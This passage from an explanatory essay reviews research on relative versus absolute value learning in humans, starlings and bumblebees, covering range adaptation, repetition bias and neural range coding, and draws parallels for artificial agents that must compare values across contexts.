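The last column contains both reversals, since 0.41 is more than 0.25 and 0.36 is more than 0.14. The €1 gain symbol is still at the top and the €1 loss symbol is still at the bottom.

One of the other models assumed that people store absolute values but that €1 feels less than ten times as good as 10 cents. It fitted the choices during learning as well as HYBRID did, and was clearly worse only on the new pairings. It may therefore be impossible to tell how an agent has stored its values from its behaviour in familiar situations.

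The mistakes don't seem to come from carelessness, because people who realised that the symbols came in fixed pairs tended to rely more on relative values. This reliance also grew as learning went on. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, a later study found similar range adaptation in eleven countries, although risk aversion varied between them.

### Relative value or habit

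In *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) dispute that people rescale values at all. When symbol A gives a reward 60% of the time and its partner B 10%, people soon choose A nearly every time. When C gives a reward 80% of the time and its partner D 70%, people waver between them. They therefore choose A more often than C during learning, and may keep choosing it out of habit.

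In their model, people learn each symbol's true value and also a repetition bias, and they choose the symbol with the higher sum of the two. The bias moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 whenever they choose the symbol and towards 0 whenever they choose its partner, so the bias ends up near the share of trials on which they chose that symbol. Suppose A has a true value of 0.6 and C has 0.8. If someone picks A on 90% of its trials and C on 60%, A scores 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and C scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the person chooses A despite knowing that C is worth more.

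Wagner and colleagues ran nine new tasks with 351 people. When both pairs of symbols appeared equally often, the results matched the earlier ones. Given two symbols that gave rewards about equally often, 73% of people preferred the one whose partner was less rewarding. In another task, the pair with the more rewarding partner appeared 50 times and the other pair 30 times, and only 29% preferred the symbol with the less rewarding partner. The partners in this task differed less than in most of the others, which might weaken an effect of relative value but shouldn't reverse it.

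Range adaptation also made a wrong prediction in two tasks with three options per context. The best options in the two contexts both averaged 70 points, so dividing by the range should have made them equally attractive. But about three quarters of people preferred the one whose alternatives were worth less.

The repetition model best fitted most of the new tasks and six older datasets, including those from Bavard and colleagues and from two experiments by Klein and colleagues. This is strong evidence that repetition matters, but it doesn't rule out relative values. Wagner and colleagues did not include HYBRID in the comparison. In one new task a relative model fitted best, even though 83% of people showed a preference that it couldn't explain. Klein and colleagues had also found that people's earlier choice frequencies did not significantly predict their bias, but they had so few participants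 that they could easily have missed an effect.

A third explanation is that people reward themselves for picking the best option available, whatever its outcome. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) tested this idea. In an experiment, 75 people chose correctly 73% of the time during learning and 65% afterwards. They were right only 40% of the time when choosing between the best option from a context of losses and the worst option from a context of gains. A model with self-reward and one with range adaptation both described these choices adequately.

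These explanations imply different repairs for an agent. An agent that has stored only relative values has lost the baseline it needs to compare contexts, while one that has stored accurate values plus a habit can drop the habit when its situation changes. People may not be able to separate their values from their habits so cleanly, since participants in Wagner and colleagues' tasks also gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often, even when the options were equally good.

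Researchers still disagree. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* (2026) continues to assume range adaptation. It uses a mixture of two ranges, one covering every outcome in the task and one covering only the current trial. In *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues (2026) gave humans and rats parallel tasks and found relative valuation in both, with some differences in detail.

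### Starlings that remembered both

Experiments with starlings partly avoid the problem of habits, because the birds learned about the options one at a time, without choosing between them. In *Context-dependent utility overrides absolute memory as a determinant of choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2010) trained the birds to peck at coloured keys or similar signals that delivered food after a delay. One context contained A, with a 5-second delay, and B, with a 10-second delay. The other contained C, also with a 10-second delay, and D, with a 20-second delay.

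When the birds could choose between B and C, they preferred C. The delays were equal, but C had been the better option in its context. The birds also preferred A to C, although each had taken half as long as its alternative. A bird that stored only ratios within a context would have had no preference. In a final test, C took 14 seconds and D took 28, so C was still the better option in its context but took longer than B. The birds were then indifferent between B and C.

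Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, report that the starlings' memory for time was independent of context, and that the birds preferred B to the 14-second C when both appeared in the same context. The starlings evidently remembered the delays accurately but kept a separate record of value, which affected their choices. An agent could fail in the same way if it updated its world model correctly but kept choosing by values it had worked out in an old context.

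Follow-up work supports the idea that the birds form these values before they have to choose. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, repeated the test with options that were equal in absolute terms, so the birds could not have chosen between them by comparing delays. How quickly a starling responds to an option presented alone also predicts what it will choose later.

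A starling's hunger when it learns about an option similarly affects its later choices. In other experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues describe, birds preferred a food signal they had learned about while hungry to one they had learned about after eating, even when that meant some extra delay. How hungry they were when they chose made no difference.

Bumblebees may retain even less information about value. *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options* (2022) reports that when bees compare options they learned about in different settings, they recall only how each one ranked in its own setting. This ranking is ordinal but local, so a bee can't use it to tell whether the best flower in a poor meadow is better than the second-best flower in a rich one.

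### Why relative values are useful

Relative values may survive in so many species because they help while the context stays the same. Choices are noisy, so small differences are easy to miss. Suppose someone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they choose correctly 97% of the time when two options differ by 50 cents. With the same noise, they would choose correctly only 59% of the time when the options differ by 5 cents. If they first divide values by the range in each context, the two differences become the same size and the choices equally easy. Among Bavard and colleagues' participants, those who relied more on relative values did better on the 10-cent pairs and worse on the new pairings.

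Subtracting a baseline helps people learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids a loss gets nothing, which is not a reward in absolute terms but is a gain relative to the expected loss. The person can therefore learn from it as they would from winning money.

The brain also has a limited range of signals. If a neuron that fires up to 50 times a second has to represent amounts from nothing to €1, a difference of 5 cents changes its rate by only 2.5 times a second. If it represents amounts only up to 10 cents, the same difference changes its rate by 25. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (2024) compares this with the retina, whose neurons adjust to the surrounding light. Recordings from monkeys had shown that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which represent the value of goods on offer, respond less to each extra unit of value when the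 range is wider. In *Partial adaptation to the value range*, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) found that these neurons adjust only partly, which fits the mixture of relative and absolute values in people's choices.

The mistakes may also have been rare in the environments where animals evolved. Starlings usually meet prey one item at a time and have to decide whether to take it or keep looking, so they need to know how it compares with whatever else is around. In *Rational choice, context dependence, and the value of information in European starlings*, Freidin and Kacelnik (2011) gave the birds cues that identified the context. The cues made their choices worse when two prey appeared together but better when prey appeared in sequence.

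People can adapt the values they store to the choices they expect to make. When experimenters led one group to expect choices between options from different contexts, that group learned values that were more absolute than those of a group that had the same experience without that expectation.

An artificial agent can have both advantages if it stores each context's average and range along with its relative values. In the experiment with payoffs of 60% and 10% in one pair and 80% and 70% in the other, the better options, A and C, both have a relative value of 0.5. The first pair has an average of 0.35 and a range of 0.5, so A is worth 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second has an average of 0.75 and a range of 0.1, so C is worth 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.8. PopArt similarly records the average and spread of its values, so it can rescale them and still recover the originals.

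### The same options in new company

In all these experiments, the options stay the same and only the alternatives presented with them change. A symbol that gave a reward 60% of the time before the switch has the same chance of giving one at first. Accurate absolute values are therefore enough to choose correctly in every new comparison, so the experiments can expose weaknesses in relative values but not in absolute ones. If the symbol had split into two kinds with different reward rates, a stored value of 60% could have been wrong for both.

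The mistakes come from valuing each context separately, so they don't count against rankings or ratios as such either. Someone who had ranked all eight of Bavard and colleagues' symbols in one list would have made every new choice correctly, and so would someone who had stored the ratios between them, with their signs, on a common scale. Cardinal utilities have the same problem if an agent fits them separately in each context and then compares them directly, as they do when designers rebuild an agent's values inside each of several world models.

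Like the people who drew balls from urns, the subjects were learning facts more than values. For example, they learned how often a symbol led to a reward or how long they had to wait after a signal.

The closest parallel in a changing world model is an agent that treats two problems as separate and then discovers they are connected. Suppose a household robot has separately learned which rooms to heat first and which appliances to run first, and then learns that heating and appliances share a limited supply of electricity. Its outcomes haven't changed, but it now has to choose between warming the bedroom and running the freezer. It couldn't make that choice using only two separate rankings, or two sets of utilities with unrelated units.
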